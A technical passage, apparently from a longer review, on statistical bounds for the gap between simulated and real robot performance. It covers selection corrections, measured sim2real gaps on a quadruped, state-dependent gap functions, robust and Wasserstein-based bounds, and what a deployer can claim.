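One test of the correction used a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom, that had to turn an egg over. The test used 20 fixed sequences of movements prepared for an egg of standard density and friction, and ran each one 30 times with both properties varied at random. The aim was to select the sequence with the lowest upper limit on the 70th percentile of its cost, and for that limit to hold with 80% confidence. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected limit held less than 80% of the time, while the corrected limit, which requires 98.9% confidence for each sequence, met the 80% target. The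 experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it did not measure the sim-to-real gap.

Hoeffding's inequality shows what the correction costs. For n outcomes between 0 and 1, it puts the true mean within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the observed mean, with error rate δ. With 30 trials and 95% confidence, this half-width is 0.25 for a single policy. For the best of 13 it is 0.32, and for the best of 340 it is 0.40. Getting back to 0.25 for 13 policies would take 51 trials each instead of 30.

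Those extra trials are hard to run on a robot but easy to run in a simulator, where 10,000 runs per policy give a half-width of only 0.02 for 340 policies. But the correction only accounts for luck in the simulated runs. It doesn't account for the tendency to pick policies that score higher in simulation than on the robot. The allowance α therefore has to be large enough for the candidate with the largest such gap, and a value measured on a typical policy may be too small.

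### Measuring the gap on a robot

In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between simulated and real performance for a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They gave each walk a score that is positive if the robot reaches the commanded speed without overshooting too far and then stays close to it. A search program looked for the commanded speed with the lowest simulated score, and then for the speed at which the simulated and real scores differed most. Subtracting the largest difference from the lowest simulated score gives a lower bound on the real robot's average score at any speed in the tested range.

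In the laboratory, the lowest simulated score was 0.014, a narrow pass. Subtracting the largest measured gap between simulated and real scores, 0.105, gave a floor of −0.091. The worst real walk scored −0.045, a failure, but above the floor. The gait would have passed on simulation alone, but the negative floor correctly indicated that it could fail.

This floor is guaranteed only if the scores change smoothly with commanded speed and the engineer knows how smoothly. The guarantee also applies to one place at a time, since the largest difference rose to 0.127 on a ramp. Akella and colleagues suspect that the laboratory failure came from the battery losing charge, a condition the search did not vary.

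In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), the same three researchers modelled a walking four-legged robot as a point that moves forward and turns. They measured the model's one-step errors against the real robot over 100 intervals of 0.1 seconds. With 95% confidence, the largest of the 100 errors exceeds at least 97% of all such errors. They then added random errors up to that size to the model and adjusted a steering controller until it avoided obstacles in at least 99% of simulated runs, again with 95% confidence. The real robot completed all ten test runs.

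Ten successes still leave a failure rate of 26% possible. The 97% guarantee also applies only to a single step, so a run of 200 steps could exceed the measured error about six times. Errors drawn at random tend to cancel out, whereas a real robot may drift the same way at every step.

### Gap functions that depend on the state

A single number for the gap is wasteful if the model is accurate in most states and poor in a few. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, learn a limit on the error that can vary with the state x and the command u. For each state variable, they look for a function γ(x, u) (unrelated to the discount factor) such that

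|average next value in the simulator − next value in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and command. Here the model is a short set of equations, and a detailed simulator with random noise plays the part of reality.

A program lays a grid of points over all possible states. At each point, it tries every command many times in the simulator and averages the results. It then fits the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured errors, plus a margin for noise in the averages. Another margin covers the states between grid points.

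The guarantee requires the states to lie in a bounded region and the list of commands to be finite. The engineer also needs upper limits on the variance of the simulator's noise and on how quickly the next state changes with the current one. The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any noise with finite variance but needs many repetitions.

Sangeerth and colleagues applied the method to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with two state variables for position and one for heading. The program ran every command 1,000 times at each grid point, and collecting the data took about 8.7 hours. The resulting limits all hold at once with 95.95% confidence. A controller that accounts for them steered the simulated robot past obstacles in 1,000 runs without a collision. A controller from the team's earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, had collided in 44 of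 1,000 runs.

In the other case, the controller had to keep a simulated pendulum within a safe range of angles and speeds. The pendulum left that range under the earlier controller, but the new one kept its average path inside the range, with 93.8% confidence.

In both cases the guarantee covers the average path, not each individual run, so the 1,000 runs without a collision are a better result than the theorem guarantees. The limits are also loose, because the learned function allows a position error of about 11 cm per time step, while the TurtleBot moves at most 1 cm in that 0.01 seconds.

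Some of the inputs are also estimates. For the model's position equation, Sangeerth and colleagues use 0.0151 as the upper limit on how much the next state can change per unit change in the current one. Moving the robot's starting point by 1 cm moves its next position by 1 cm, so the true limit is at least 1. The published error limits are wide enough to cover this mistake, but it shows how much the guarantee relies on such constants.

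The method is still far from usable on a walking robot. A grid that is manageable for three variables is impossible for the 58 joint angles and speeds of a G1. Sangeerth and colleagues also leave measuring the gap on real data to future work, so their guarantee currently applies only between two computer models.

### Allowing for states that never occurred in simulation

A robust Markov decision process applies the worst case to each step instead of to the long-run distribution. In every state, the calculation considers all next-state distributions within a set distance of the simulator's and uses the one that leads to the lowest return:

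W(s) = reward in s + γ × lowest average of W over the next state

If the distance is total variation, the worst distribution can put a share ε of the probability on a state that the simulator never reached, such as a fall. For a policy that always stays upright in simulation, with falls worth nothing, the equation becomes W = R + γ(1 − ε)W, so W = R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). This is exactly what remains after subtracting Lobel and Parr's tight limit. With a KL or chi-squared distance, the worst distribution cannot put any probability on next states that have zero probability in the simulator.

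Unlike Khor and Weng's reweighting, this approach accounts for the order of events. But the engineer needs an error limit for every state, and has to list the unsimulated states and give them a value. The calculation also has to cover all the states, which is only approximately possible for a humanoid. The standard version chooses the worst error separately in each state, so it can make the floor slippery when the heel lands and grippy when the toe pushes off, although no real floor behaves like that.

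Total variation also does not account for how far apart two states are, which is a drawback for robots. If the knee is always at 0.30 radians in the simulator and always at 0.31 on the robot, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance, which Dao and Fern used to fit their simulator, is 0.01, because it measures how far the probability has to move. If the reward changes by at most L per radian, the average reward differs by at most L × 0.01 between the simulator and the robot.

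For this reason, a Wasserstein limit can cover states the simulator never visited, as long as they are close to ones it did. But the reward has to change gradually. A measure that is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise has no finite L, so a Wasserstein limit gives no direct guarantee about falls. An engineer would have to replace that measure with a graded one, such as torso angle.

Errors can also grow from one step to the next. Let w be the largest one-step Wasserstein error, and suppose that a small difference between two states grows by at most a factor g per step. The same argument as for the simulation lemma then limits the change in return to

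γwL / ((1 − γ)(1 − γg))

provided that g is below 1/γ, or about 1.01 for γ = 0.99. With L = 1, g = 1 and w = 0.0001, the limit is 1% of the return scale when the largest reward is 1. If g reaches 1/γ, the formula gives no limit at all. Wang, Herbert and Gao found the same threshold for performance that is jagged as a function of the network's weights. A robot that is tipping over can easily exceed it.

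*PolySim* (2025) uses a Wasserstein bound to argue for training humanoid policies in several simulators at once. If the real physics is closer to some blend of the simulators than to any one of them, the blend has a smaller upper bound on its sim-to-real gap. This assumption is plausible when the simulators err in different directions, but if they all leave out motor heating, so does every blend. The proof also compares only upper bounds, so the blend has a better guarantee but not necessarily a smaller gap.

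A Wasserstein distance is easy to estimate for one joint but hard to estimate for the whole body. A joint-by-joint comparison like Dao and Fern's can miss differences, because two gaits can match on every joint separately but coordinate the joints differently, and one of the two can make the robot fall.

### What a deployer can claim

Take a policy that falls in 1% of simulated trials, and suppose that the laboratory has run enough of them to know this rate precisely. What it can claim about the robot depends on the kind of bound:

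| Basis | Claim about the robot | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case with k = 0.25 | It falls in at most 6% of trials | The real distribution lies within the radius |
| Vincent and colleagues' method with α = 0.05 | It falls in at most 6% of trials | The simulator understates falls by at most 5 percentage points |
| Simulation lemma with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 | The discounted return is lower by at most 9% of its maximum | The error limit holds in every state |
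| Wasserstein distance W | The average reward differs by at most L × W | The reward changes gradually, by at most L per unit of distance |
| 59 robot trials without a fall | It falls in less than 5% of trials, with 95% confidence | The trials are independent and match the conditions of use |

Only the robot trials support a claim that does not depend on the simulator. A claim based on a gap measured on the robot, like the one Akella and colleagues measured for walking speed, depends on both robot data and assumptions about the conditions between those tested.

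A laboratory that doesn't know the radius can still work backwards from the performance it needs. Suppose policy B has to average at least 0.80. Its worst-case score stays above that up to k = 0.84, where B spends 25% of the time in its bad state, compared with 5% in simulation. B therefore meets the requirement unless its bad state is more than five times as common on the robot as in the simulator, or the robot does something that never happened in simulation. An engineer who has watched similar policies walk can judge how likely that is much more easily than they can judge a value of k alone.
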